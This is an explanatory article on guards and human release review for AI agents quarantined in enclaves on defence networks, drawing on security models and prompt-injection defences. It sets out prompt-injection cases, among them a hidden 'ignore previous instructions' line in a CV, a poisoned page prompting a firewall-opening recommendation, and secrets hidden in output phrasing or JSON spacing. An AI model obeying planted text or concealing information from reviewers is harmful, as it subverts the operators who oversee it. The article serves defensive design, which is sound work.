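# Human Reviewers and Release Guards for the Output of Quarantined AI Agents

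## What a quarantined agent enclave is and how its output gets out

A quarantined agent enclave is a closed computing environment in which an AI agent reads untrusted material, such as foreign documents, web pages or messages from strangers. Output can leave the enclave only by one permitted route, the return channel. Enclaves suit defence networks, which must take in a great deal of outside material and also contain privileged systems. These are systems outside the enclave that can act, such as weapons, cyber tools, network controllers and command systems. The agent has no access to these systems, but its conclusions must reach people outside the enclave to be useful. The return channel therefore usually has two checks. One is a guard, a device or program between two networks that passes only what its rules allow. The other is release review, in which a person decides whether a particular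 output may leave.

### Why the agent gets no tools

An AI agent is a large language model with software around it that turns some of the model's text into actions. The model only continues text, one small piece (a "token") at a time. The software gives it a task and some material. When the model writes a request in an agreed form, such as to open a file or run a search, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there, and the loop repeats until the task ends. The user's instructions and the documents the agent reads end up in the same stretch of text, which is important for security.

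In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the model will read, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model does so. An injected model is one whose behaviour has been changed by such text, so that its output serves the attacker.

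David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. The title of the piece refers to SQL injection, an older attack that many engineers take to be the same thing. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a field on a web form, such as the name field, and the database runs it. Engineers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", in which the program sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command, whatever it contains.

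Language models do not separate instructions from data. They only predict the most likely next token from the text they are given. David C lists the defences that researchers are trying: detecting injection attempts, training models to give instructions more weight than data that looks like instructions, and marking the data so that the model can tell where it begins. All of them try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. Lists of forbidden phrases work worst, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

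This argument is based on how models work, and it is properly hedged ("very possible", "a good chance"). It proves nothing about a better architecture that someone may invent, and it includes no measured success rate for attacks on current models. The hedge makes little difference to the designer of a military system, because the attacker chooses the wording and the timing and can try again after failing.

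Designers therefore need to ask how much damage an injected model can do. David C treats the model as a "confused deputy", the security engineer's term for a component that has authority and is tricked into using it by somebody who has none. A designer who gives such a model a tool should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct control of it. This leads to a rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it processes. An agent that reads a bug report from an anonymous stranger should have only the stranger's powers. A stranger has none on a military network, so the agent is put in an enclave.

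Official advice on agents in general is similar but less stark. In 2026, the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance that, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), tells organisations to start with discrete, low-risk tasks and to give an agent only the access it needs.

### One way in, and what that leaves open

Outside material often enters an enclave through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in one direction only. The usual design is an optical fibre with a light source at the outer end and a light sensor at the inner end. Because the inner end has no light source, neither a software fault nor an attacker can make it send anything back. Computers normally confirm to one another that each piece of a message has arrived. They can't do this across a diode, so software on the outer side has to supply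 the expected confirmations itself and send spare copies of the data in case some is lost. Attackers also get no response through the diode. David C expects them to need several tries to refine an injection, so a diode forces them to practise elsewhere, for instance on their own copy of a similar model. This is only a modest obstacle if the enclave runs a model that anyone can download.

A data diode does not inspect content, so a hostile sentence crosses it as easily as a harmless one. The enclave's designers therefore have to assume that its agent may have been prompt-injected.

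The diode does not protect the return channel, which runs on a different wire. A second, outward-pointing diode on that channel would stop anyone on the far side from sending commands back through it into the enclave, but it would still let a poisoned report reach a network controller. The return channel therefore needs a system that examines the data passing through it. Engineers call a system of this kind, which joins networks with different security rules, a "cross domain solution". The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, says such a system should block every flow by default, pass only data that conforms to a stated policy, and leave no way around the components that do the checking.

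The same guidance notes that such systems typically protect the more sensitive or trusted side of a connection from the less trusted one, but that threats can also come from the trusted side. An enclave can be both sensitive and untrusted. It may hold secrets, because the agent often needs sensitive background to understand what it reads, and it is also full of text written by strangers. Every release therefore involves deciding both to treat the output as less secret than its source (downgrading) and to treat it as trustworthy although its source is not (endorsement).

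### The Guard and its watch officer

The idea of having a person check output before its release is much older than AI agents. In the 1970s the US Department of Defense wanted computers that could hold information at several levels of secrecy, and most of its projects followed a formal model by Bell and LaPadula. Under that model, a user cleared for Secret cannot read Top Secret files, and a program working with Top Secret files cannot write into Secret ones, which is called a write-down. Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, surveyed the field for the Naval Research Laboratory and found that virtually every application needed functions that broke the model. For example, a commander on the lower network may be entitled to an answer stored in the higher database.

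The Guard was a device for making such exceptions under supervision. Walker, who worked at the Department of Defense, described it in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980). The Guard stood between two ordinary database systems at different security levels. A query from the lower system passed through the Guard to the higher one. The reply came back to the Guard, where operators or programs sanitised it by removing whatever was too secret. The Guard then had to show the sanitised reply to a Security Watch Officer, who decided its classification. If that was at or below the lower system's clearance, the Guard could forward the reply. Otherwise the reply went back for more sanitising.

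Landwehr's survey describes the same arrangement under the name ACCAT Guard, after a Navy test facility for command and control. The contractor Logicon was building it for the Navy and the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. In this account, several operators could work at once, and they monitored the queries going up as well as cleaning the replies. Landwehr mentions no watch officer, so it is unclear whether the two-stage procedure ever ran as Walker described it. The survey lists the ACCAT Guard as too incomplete to evaluate. Its builders had planned to run it on a new secure operating system, but the development contract for that system ended in December 1980 after poor performance. A prototype ran on ordinary UNIX.

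The US Army tested a related system, the FORSCOM Guard, which sat between several terminals and one host computer of the military's worldwide command network. A single operator screened the traffic for all the terminals. To help the operator, Logicon built in a good deal of knowledge about what users were likely to be doing, so that the automatic filter could be more accurate. The system worked well enough for the Army to continue testing it, though Landwehr records some complaints from users. Two more guards were being designed, one for NASA's shuttle planning and one for an air intelligence system in Korea. Their designers intended both to work without an operator.

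The survey also covers SIGMA, a military message system that made users confirm any action that could send information to the wrong level. Most users confirmed everything without understanding it or thinking about what it implied. Landwehr gives no figures, and these were ordinary users interrupted in their own work, not officers whose job was to review. Still, this is the earliest warning about reviewer fatigue in this history, and the system had no adversary in it.

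The largest difference between the Guard and an agent enclave is that the Guard's watch officer did not face an adversary. A reply from the upper database might contain a fact that was too secret for the lower one, but nobody had written the reply to get that fact past the watch officer. A prompt-injected model can write its output to get past a human reviewer. The watch officer also had to judge only the reply's classification, and whoever kept the database was responsible for its accuracy.

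Classification may not remain a human job. In October 2026, the Pentagon launched a pilot that will use AI to manage its classification processes, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence and Vincent, 2026). According to the memo behind the pilot, outdated classification procedures have caused "dysfunction". If such tools ever replace the watch officer, one model will be reviewing another's output.

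### The release path

NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), published in May, describes cross domain as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in each flow of data, and "not just a single appliance", such as a guard installed between two networks, that is meant to eliminate risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the central idea as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves from one zone of trust to another. The guidance replaces the NCSC's older security principles for new designs, but it isn't finished. Template patterns are still to come, and in October 2026 the NCSC was asking companies to help shape the next stages at a briefing advertised in *Cross domain* (2026) by the trade body techUK.

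The guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks by people who can find unknown flaws in deployed systems and chain several attacks together. An organisation running an enclave would have to expect such attacks on the guard too. A model compromised by prompt injection might produce a file designed to crash or take over the program that inspects it.

Applied to an agent enclave, a pipeline of this kind has six steps.

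1. Permitted form. Before the agent starts work, the designers fix what an output may look like: a record with set fields, a page of prose, a proposed command.
2. Automated checks. The guard tests each output against its rules and stops those that fail. A dirty-word filter, which stops or flags any output containing a term on a list, is the simplest such check.
3. Routing. Rules settle which outputs go to a person, and to which person.
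4. Human review. The reviewer approves the output, rejects it or sends it back, much as the watch officer did.
5. Release. The guard passes on what the reviewer approved, and only that.
6. Audit. The system keeps a record of what left and who let it go, so that somebody can trace a bad release afterwards and find out how well the reviewers are doing.

People tend to neglect the last of these. Landwehr observed in 1981 that audit trails were usually too long and boring for anyone to check properly, and that once a program does the checking, defeating the program is enough to defeat the audit.

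### What is public about agents on defence networks

AI agents already work on at least one defence network. US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build them. By October, the unit had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles such as network analyst and analytic support, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that the task force trains the agents, has them operate in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and over time lets them work inside the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. Human operators check an agent's work and retrain it before moving on with it to the next task. Each agent needs a job qualification before it gets a mission, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human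 forces*. Eubank said that no agent had yet strayed.

These accounts are good evidence that the agents exist and that people supervise them, but weak evidence about enclaves. The sandbox Eubank described is a training ground that an agent eventually leaves, whereas in an enclave the agent stays and its output leaves. Eubank did not say whether the agents that read hostile material are separate from those that can change the network, what form their findings take, whether a guard filters those findings, or how much of the output a person reads before anything acts on it. The accounts don't show how the return channel of a working military agent is designed, or whether it has one.

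It is a little clearer how the role of human reviewers may change. Eubank spoke of writing guardrails from what human operators have learned and then "incrementally" reducing them. The U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* calls speed the primary weapon in this kind of work. Having a person approve each release is slow, so there will be pressure to reduce human approval in any return channel that relies on it.

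### A running example

No real return channel is open to inspection, so this example is invented. Suppose an enclave reads outside vulnerability reports for a military network. A vulnerability report is a notice that a piece of software has a flaw an attacker could use. Software companies, academics, hobbyists and people nobody can identify all write these reports, so the material is untrusted. There is also a lot of it. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to prepare for a wave of software fixes that will address decades of accumulated neglect. The agent compares each report with a sensitive list of what the network runs, and works out whether the network has the flaw and what to do about it.

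The enclave produces 400 outputs a day, of three kinds.

| Output | Number a day | What a bad one might do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-field record (product, version, severity, affected or not) | 300 | Mark a flawed server as unaffected, so that nobody repairs it |
| Prose report for analysts | 80 | Talk the analysts out of an urgent repair, or reveal what the network runs |
| Proposed configuration change | 20 | Open a path through a firewall under the name of a fix |

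One output in 2,000 is bad, meaning its release would do harm. At 400 outputs a day, that is one bad output every five days, or about 73 among the year's 146,000. The rate is invented, like everything else in this example. It represents an event that is rare but certain to happen eventually.

Because bad outputs are so rare, a reviewer's overall accuracy is almost no evidence of whether the review works. A reviewer who approved every output without reading it would be right 99.95% of the time but would let through all 73 bad outputs in the year.

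The averages can also mislead, because an attacker has no reason to produce bad outputs at the same rate in all three kinds, or to space them five days apart. At equal rates, about 55 of the 73 would be records, 15 would be prose reports and only three or four would be configuration changes. But months might pass without a bad output, and then six proposed configuration changes could arrive in one afternoon, all citing the same convincing report.

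## Two judgements in every release: secrecy and trustworthiness

Anyone who releases an output from an enclave has to decide whether it reveals something the recipient should not know and whether the recipient can safely act on it. The answers are independent. A proposed firewall change can contain no secrets and still open the network to an attacker, and an accurate report can reveal what the network runs. Computer scientists worked out rules for both questions in the 1970s. The two sets of rules restrict the flow of information in opposite directions, so a guard that enforces one does very little to enforce the other.

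### Rules for secrets and rules for trust

The 1970s Guard made supervised exceptions to a secrecy model that began with *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973). The model gives every file and running program a secrecy level and sets two rules. Under "no read up", a program cleared for Secret cannot open a Top Secret file. Under "no write down", a program working at Top Secret cannot save a file in a Secret folder.

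The ban on write-downs exists because programs may be faulty or hostile, even when the people running them are cleared for Top Secret and can presumably keep a secret. With both rules in force, information can only move upwards, whatever a program tries to do. An injected model therefore cannot put a secret into a less secret file, even if an attacker fully controls the model.

None of this protects a file from tampering. Kenneth Biba took up that problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. One of Biba's examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs read it, so it can't be very secret. But military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. One label can't express both facts, so Biba gave each file a second label, its integrity level. This reflects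 the damage that sabotage could do, whereas the secrecy level reflects the damage from disclosure.

Biba proposed several policies for using these labels. According to Young's *Modeling Integrity*, the one with lasting influence is "strict integrity", which reverses the secrecy rules.

- No read down: a program may read a file only if the file's integrity is at least as high as its own. A program that aims artillery cannot load a map that any visitor may edit.
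- No write up: a program may write to a file only if the file's integrity is no higher than its own. A web browser cannot edit the firewall's rules.

An agent that reads strangers' documents breaks the ban on reading down as soon as it starts work, unless its own integrity is already at the lowest level. Another of Biba's policies, the "low-water mark", suits it better. A program may read anything, but its integrity drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read, and only restarting the program restores it. Biba found this awkward because a program can lose write access to files it needs to change. The policy is about right for an agent in an enclave, and it predates by almost fifty years the similar rule David C borrowed, that a model's privileges should fall to those of the party whose text it processes.

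Biba also proved that, under the low-water mark policy, if information travels from one file to another through any chain of programs, the last file's integrity can be no higher than the first's. So having a second model summarise or polish the agent's report does not make it more trustworthy.

### The authorised exceptions

An organisation that followed all four rules without exception would get very little out of an enclave. Downgrading and endorsement are the authorised exceptions. Downgrading, which computer scientists often call "declassification", permits a write-down, and endorsement lets a trusted system rely on information from an untrusted source.

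Which of them a release needs depends on where the output is going.

| The enclave, compared with the destination | Downgrading | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Less secret (an enclave full of public web pages reports to a Secret network) | Not needed | Needed |
| Equally secret (a Secret enclave advises a controller on a Secret network) | Not needed | Needed |
| More secret (a Secret enclave sends repair advice to an uncleared contractor) | Needed | Needed |

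Two networks are equally secret only if they also hold the same compartments, which are subject areas with their own access lists. If two Secret networks hold different compartments, neither ranks above the other, and a release between them may still need downgrading.

Every case in the table needs endorsement, because the agent has read text from strangers and someone at the destination intends to rely on its output. The only exception is when the destination continues to treat the output as untrusted, which means it can't act on it.

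Traditional guards are weakest where the enclave is no more secret than its destination. *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture*, by Heckman, Schell and Reed, lists the usual jobs of a guard. It scans data moving up for viruses, to protect the integrity of the higher network, and it filters data moving down for dirty words or sanitises it. The paper adds that the downward jobs often require a human reviewer, because software cannot reliably establish that data contains no secret. The output of an enclave of public web pages that reports to a Secret network might therefore pass through a virus scanner but no human review. Suppose the enclave's agent has been reading a poisoned page and now recommends opening a port in the firewall, describing this as a fix. The recommendation contains no virus and no secret, so a guard built only to stop leaks will pass it, as designed.

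Heckman and colleagues put both secrecy and integrity labels into their own guard. They trust one process to downgrade a message's secrecy label and others to raise its integrity label as it moves through the guard. The raised label is good evidence that the message came by the proper route and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message was true when it arrived.

### Keeping the attacker out of the decision to downgrade

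An attacker who can't break a system's rules can try to exploit the exceptions to them. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a condition meant to prevent this. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) restates the central idea, which is that attackers should not be able to influence what a system releases or whether it releases anything. The paper illustrates this with a one-line program that publishes a secret z if a switch x is on. An attacker who can flip x controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can get some other secret copied into z controls what it releases. The program is robust only against attackers who can do neither.

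The formal definition compares four runs of a program. Take two possible secrets, s₁ and s₂, and two possible attacks, a₁ and a₂, and write out(s, a) for everything the attacker can see. The program is robust if, for every such choice,

out(s₁, a₁) = out(s₂, a₁) implies out(s₁, a₂) = out(s₂, a₂).

In words, if one attack cannot tell two secrets apart, no other attack can either. An attacker who tampers then learns no more than one who only watches. (The full definition exempts attacks that reveal too little through the attacker's own clumsiness.)

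An enclave that sends advice to an outside contractor can easily fail this test. Suppose the secret is which version of its mail server the network runs. An ordinary vulnerability report about a printer driver produces the same advice whatever the version. But if an attacker hides a sentence in the report telling the agent to mention the mail server's version as useful background, the advice changes with the secret, so the attacker has influenced what the enclave releases.

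A reviewer's authority to release the advice doesn't solve this problem, because the reviewer may still be choosing among texts that an attacker helped to write. Zdancewic makes a similar point about programs, arguing that checking that code has the authority to downgrade is not robust when untrusted information is present.

A leak also isn't always visible to a reviewer who inspects the output. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) revisits an example by Wittbold and Johnson. A program picks a random bit x and shows it to an insider, who sends back a bit y. The program then publishes x XOR y, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The random x is supposed to hide y. But an insider who wants to leak a secret bit z can send back z XOR x. The two copies of x cancel, so the program publishes z itself, which looks to the reviewer like any other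 0 or 1.

### The matching condition on endorsement

Strict robustness rules out many acceptable systems that let outsiders influence a release to some extent, so Myers and colleagues also defined a weaker version, "qualified robustness", which allows a system to endorse untrusted data and then let it affect what is released. Release review works much like this. But the guarantee is only as good as the endorsement, and for years the theory did not limit what a system could endorse.

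Cecchetti and colleagues limit endorsement with a condition they call transparent endorsement, under which a system may endorse information only if whoever wrote it could also have read it. Nonmalleable information flow combines this condition with robust declassification. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one.

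Their example of a sealed-bid auction shows why it matters whether an author can read what they wrote. Alice sends a sealed bid, which Bob can't open. But the system lets Bob compute with the sealed value, so he submits "Alice's bid plus one", still sealed. If the auctioneer endorses this as a genuine bid, Bob wins by the smallest possible margin without learning what Alice offered. The auctioneer's mistake is to endorse something that Bob wrote but could not have read.

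Prompt injection lets an attacker do the same to an enclave. Suppose a planted sentence tells the agent to find the most important server on the network's list and recommend switching it off for maintenance. The attacker has never seen the list, but the agent fills in the server's name. Anyone who endorses the recommendation gives the attacker power over a server the attacker could not have named.

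Cecchetti and colleagues designed a programming language and proved that, within it, no sequence of downgradings and endorsements can release data that is both secret and untrusted. If the same rule applied to enclaves, anything the agent worked out from a stranger's report together with the network's secret list would have to stay inside for good. That would be a severe restriction, because producing such results is much of what an enclave is for. The theorem covers only programs whose labels a compiler can check, so an organisation may still look at the risk and decide to accept it. But it should know that it is accepting that risk, and that a reviewer who signs off such an output is taking the step the theorem forbids.

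A cleaner design keeps the secrets out of the enclave. The agent reads the vulnerability report and outputs only the affected product and versions, and an ordinary program on the trusted side compares these with the secret list. Because the enclave holds no secrets, the output cannot reveal any and needs no downgrading. However, an agent with no background about the network will understand less of what it reads, which will make this design unsuitable for some work.

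Even then, the output may be false. A stranger who can read everything they submit can still lie about a version number. Transparent endorsement rules out one kind of bad endorsement, but trusting the remaining output requires a separate reason.

### Whether an expert can judge the text on its merits

The reviewer is the usual candidate for judging whether output is trustworthy. But an injected model writes the text under review, so a reviewer who sees only that text is relying on evidence the attacker controls.

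An approval makes an output more trustworthy only if the reviewer is more likely to approve good outputs than bad ones. Suppose one in 2,000 outputs is bad. If the reviewer approves every good output and half the bad ones, about one in 4,000 approved outputs is bad. But if the injected model can write text that looks just as good as honest text, the reviewer approves good and bad outputs at the same rate, and one in 2,000 approved outputs is still bad.

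A competent expert can judge some outputs on their merits, whoever wrote them. A valid mathematical proof is valid even if an enemy supplied it, and an engineer who knows the network can read a three-line firewall change and work out what it will do. This kind of review works when everything that matters to the judgement is on the page or already known to the reviewer, and the reviewer has time to work through all of it. Biba's theory allows for this. As MITRE presents it, a program's integrity depends on its pedigree, meaning that someone outside the system once found it sound and the rules have since stopped untrusted parties from altering it. An expert who checks a proof line by line makes that finding afresh, so the pedigree no longer matters.

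Most of what an enclave produces can't be verified just by reading it, the way a proof can. "Server 14 is not affected" is a claim about a server, so rereading the sentence can't show whether it is true. A summary that leaves out the one urgent report reads just as well as a complete one. A sound recommendation can still help an attacker if it sends the engineers to the least urgent of ten repairs. For outputs like these, expertise helps only if the expert also has information the agent did not write, such as the server's own version record.

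Secrecy is easier to judge from the text alone than trustworthiness is. A reviewer who knows the secrets can usually recognise one stated in plain words, but not one that a model has hidden in its choice of phrasing.

### DCID 6/3 and its replacement

US intelligence agencies once had rules, under a directive called DCID 6/3, that distinguished between the two judgements. The directive's manual, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Protecting Sensitive Compartmented Information Within Information Systems*, covers "controlled interfaces", which are mechanisms, such as guards, that control what flows between two systems. An agency could use one interface to check both secrecy and integrity, use a separate interface for each, or divide the work among several.

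For secrecy, the Director required traffic review, which checked the classification of all outgoing traffic by its label or content. Under controlled release, only traffic that the review had explicitly permitted could leave. The interface also had to log each release, identifying the releaser, the recipient and the data.

To protect integrity, the Director required an interface on every flow into a connected system, including flows between systems of equal secrecy, which matches the endorsement column in the table above. The integrity checks were much less thorough. The interface had to scan for malicious code "as feasible", confirm that each message had an authorised recipient, and filter traffic by such things as address and protocol. None of these checks tests whether a message is true. The secrecy log had to record a releaser, whereas the integrity log had to record a sender and a recipient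 but nobody who had vouched for the content.

The Director of Central Intelligence recognized that secrecy can depend on integrity. A system belonged in the highest integrity class if corrupting its data would damage confidentiality. Robust declassification addresses the same concern.

In September 2008 the Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, signed *ICD 503*, a directive from his office (ODNI) that replaced DCID 6/3 and its manual. According to Nextgov's *ODNI* (2008), managers could now accept weaker security in return for better intelligence, because the main goal was to protect an agency's ability to do its work, "not just to protect its information assets". The version signed in October 2024, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, deals mostly with who may accept a risk, and leaves technical standards to the intelligence community's chief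 information officer. An authorising official decides whether a system may operate, based on somebody else's assessment. This approval covers the whole system, so somebody still has to approve each output.

### Who should sign

A person acting for the owner of the secrets in the enclave should sign for secrecy, because that person knows what is secret and whom a leak would hurt. If the enclave holds secrets from several owners, each owner has a claim to be consulted.

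The person responsible for the destination should sign the endorsement. For a firewall change, that is the engineer who runs the firewall. The engineer knows what the change would do, has records the agent never touched, and will have to deal with the consequences. The owner of the secrets usually has none of these advantages.

Neither signature should come from the team that runs the agent, because that team has an interest in showing that its outputs get used. This separation has precedent. DCID 6/3 barred one person from both implementing a system's security and examining it at the operational level, and ODNI still bars security assessors from authorising the systems they assess.

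Biba thought it impractical to divide people's trustworthiness, since someone who can be relied on not to leak information is unlikely to sabotage it. That seems right, so whether one person can give both signatures depends on their knowledge, not their loyalty. A small unit with one suitably qualified person can let that person sign twice, as long as the log has two entries and each records what the person checked. With a single "approve" button, nobody could tell after a bad release whether the reviewer had misjudged the output's trustworthiness or had never considered it.

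An endorsement should also name the use it covers. An engineer may endorse a report as fit for analysts to read but not for a firewall to execute, yet systems that receive the report as trusted will pass it on as trusted. ODNI warns that a risk one agency accepts is in effect a risk for all of them.

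## Choosing the form an output may take

The designers of an enclave largely determine how hard release review will be when they decide what the agent may produce. If the only permitted outputs are "affected" and "not affected", a program can check the form of every output, and the reviewer has one claim to judge. If the agent may instead write a page of prose, the reviewer has to look for secrets, errors, omissions and slanted advice in text that an attacker may have shaped.

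*Security and Privacy Controls* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains a version of this idea. Its control AC-4 covers the flow of information within and between systems, and the enhancement AC-4(14) specifies filters between security domains "requiring fully enumerated formats that restrict data structure and content". In such a format, the designers have listed in advance everything an output may contain. Under AC-4(9), organisations write automatic filters wherever a program can make the decision and may use human review where it can't, so the choice of format also determines how much people will have to read.

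### Six forms, from a fixed list to code

The table puts the main forms in rough order of risk, with examples from the enclave that reads vulnerability reports.

| Form | Example | What a program can check completely | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a fixed list | "Affected", "not affected" or "unclear" | The value is on the list | Whether it is the right value |
| Bounded number | Severity, a whole number from 0 to 10 | The number is whole and in range | Whether it is accurate |
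| Record of such fields | Product, version, severity, affected or not | Every field, and whether the fields fit together (the product has such a version) | Whether the record is true |
| Templated text | "Update [product] to [version]" | The fixed wording, and any slot that takes a listed value | Whether the advice is sound, and any slot that takes free text |
| Free prose | A two-page assessment | Length, character set, presence of listed words | Truth, omissions, slant and most secrets |
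| Code or configuration | A firewall change | Grammar and, in simple rule languages, which traffic a rule admits | Whether anyone should want that effect and, for general code, what the effect is |

Limits on a number have to cover its length as well as its meaning. Any computer file can be written as one very long number, so a field that accepts numbers of any size could carry the network's whole inventory.

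A template restricts output only as much as its least restrictive field does. NIST's discussion of AC-4(14) mentions limiting field length and allowing only letters and digits. Both limits are useful, but a 40-character field of letters and digits can still hold "ignorepreviousinstructions", which a language model can read without the spaces. Restricting the field to one of 16 listed values would keep such text out.

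Code is riskier than prose because a machine runs it without anyone interpreting it first. This difference disappears if another AI agent with tools reads the prose, since the prose can contain a prompt injection. Among machine-readable outputs, a firewall rule is much easier to check than a script, because a program can calculate which traffic the rule lets through, but no program can predict what every script will do.

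Text can still carry an attack after it is put into labelled fields. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single undefended agent. When the agent that read the untrusted material had to pass on its findings in JSON, a standard notation for labelled fields, 92 of the attacks (14.18%) still worked. Two (0.31%) worked when the reading agent was separated from the tools but did not have to use JSON, and none worked when both measures were used.

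The guard should also write each record afresh instead of forwarding the enclave's copy. Two JSON records can have the same meaning but differ in spacing or field order, and an injected model could hide information in those differences. Open Security Architecture's *AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement* reproduces NIST's enhancement for this, AC-4(24), under which a system parses incoming data into a standard internal format and regenerates it from there. Rejected records are worth investigating. David C recommends watching for failed requests, which can reveal an attack in its early stages.

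### Quarantined models

Recent designs for AI agents apply the same idea within ordinary software. Many build on the "dual LLM" pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text, has no tools and only returns answers. An enclave resembles the quarantined half of this design, with a guard and a reviewer between it and the privileged systems.

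In the strictest version, the privileged model never sees the answers either. If the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then output an instruction to send a message to VAR1 without seeing the address.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, including this one. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the "plan-then-execute" pattern, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything. If the plan is to email today's calendar to the user's boss, a hostile calendar entry can't add a second email, but it can change the contents of the one the boss receives.

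The "map-reduce" pattern suits an enclave well. A separate model reads each file and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can then cause its own misclassification but cannot affect how the system treats any other file. In the vulnerability enclave, a fresh copy of the model would read each report, so a poisoned report could corrupt only its own record.

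CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, extends the dual LLM pattern. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model to fill in values, tracks where each value came from, and can block an action that breaks a policy.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that ranks answers by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer ranks lowest, followed by a choice from a fixed list and then free text. Suppose an agent must add a meeting to the calendar if any recent email asks for one. A policy can let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from those emails, because the answer carries only one bit from the untrusted text, but stop it from acting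 on a free-text answer. Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework in May 2026, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list reach the privileged model. Their shopping agent receives each customer review as two scores out of ten. Their bug-fixing agent receives the bug's category and the numbers of the suspect files and lines, but never the bug report itself. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies a similar restriction to web browsing. Its system hides the parts of a page that strangers can write and lets the agent ask a quarantined model about them, provided that the answer fits a declared type.

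These designs stop injected commands very well, but with some of them the agent completes fewer tasks. CaMeL and FIDES are usually tested on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack, with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reran CaMeL on it. In every row of the table, the defended agent resisted all the attacks in the test.

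| Design | Test | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as rerun by Hu and colleagues | AgentDojo | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Typed values (Jacob and colleagues) | Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Typed values (Jacob and colleagues) | Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% |
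| Typed values (Jacob and colleagues) | Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL fewer retries than its default to save computing time, and put the original result at about 35%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar rerun, in which an adapted CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and finished 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

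Some of these losses are deliberate. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Others occurred because the models handled variables poorly, and a stronger model helped. FIDES finished 41% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 68% with the company's later o1. Both models are now old, so the losses are probably smaller with current ones. The FIDES tests did not restrict answers to a fixed type, so they are evidence for its labels and policies but not for the one-bit answer.

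The results of Jacob and colleagues are more useful for choosing a format. Using typed values does not reduce successes in shopping and scheduling, where a few scores or time slots hold nearly everything the agent needs. It reduces successes by a third in bug fixing, where the explanation in the report matters.

### How much a format can carry

Capacity is one measure of how narrow a format is. If an output can take N different values, an injected model can use it to send at most log₂ N bits, however capable the model is. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among 16 values carries four. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this to a program that forces every message into one of D permitted values, and calculates that a hostile prompt can leak at most log₂(D + 1) bits per message. The extra value accounts for a rejection, which an observer may also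 notice.

Suppose the designers of the vulnerability enclave give each record three fields with 16 possible values each. One field holds the product family, another the version range, and the last combines eight levels of severity with whether the network is affected. The 300 daily records can then carry

300 × 3 × log₂ 16 = 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes.

If each of the 80 daily prose reports is 2,500 bytes long, together they can carry up to

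80 × 2,500 × 8 = 1,600,000 bits.

The true figure for prose is lower, because the reports must read as English and most strings of bytes don't. Even so, the upper limit for one day of reports is higher than the limit for a year of records, which is about 1.3 million bits.

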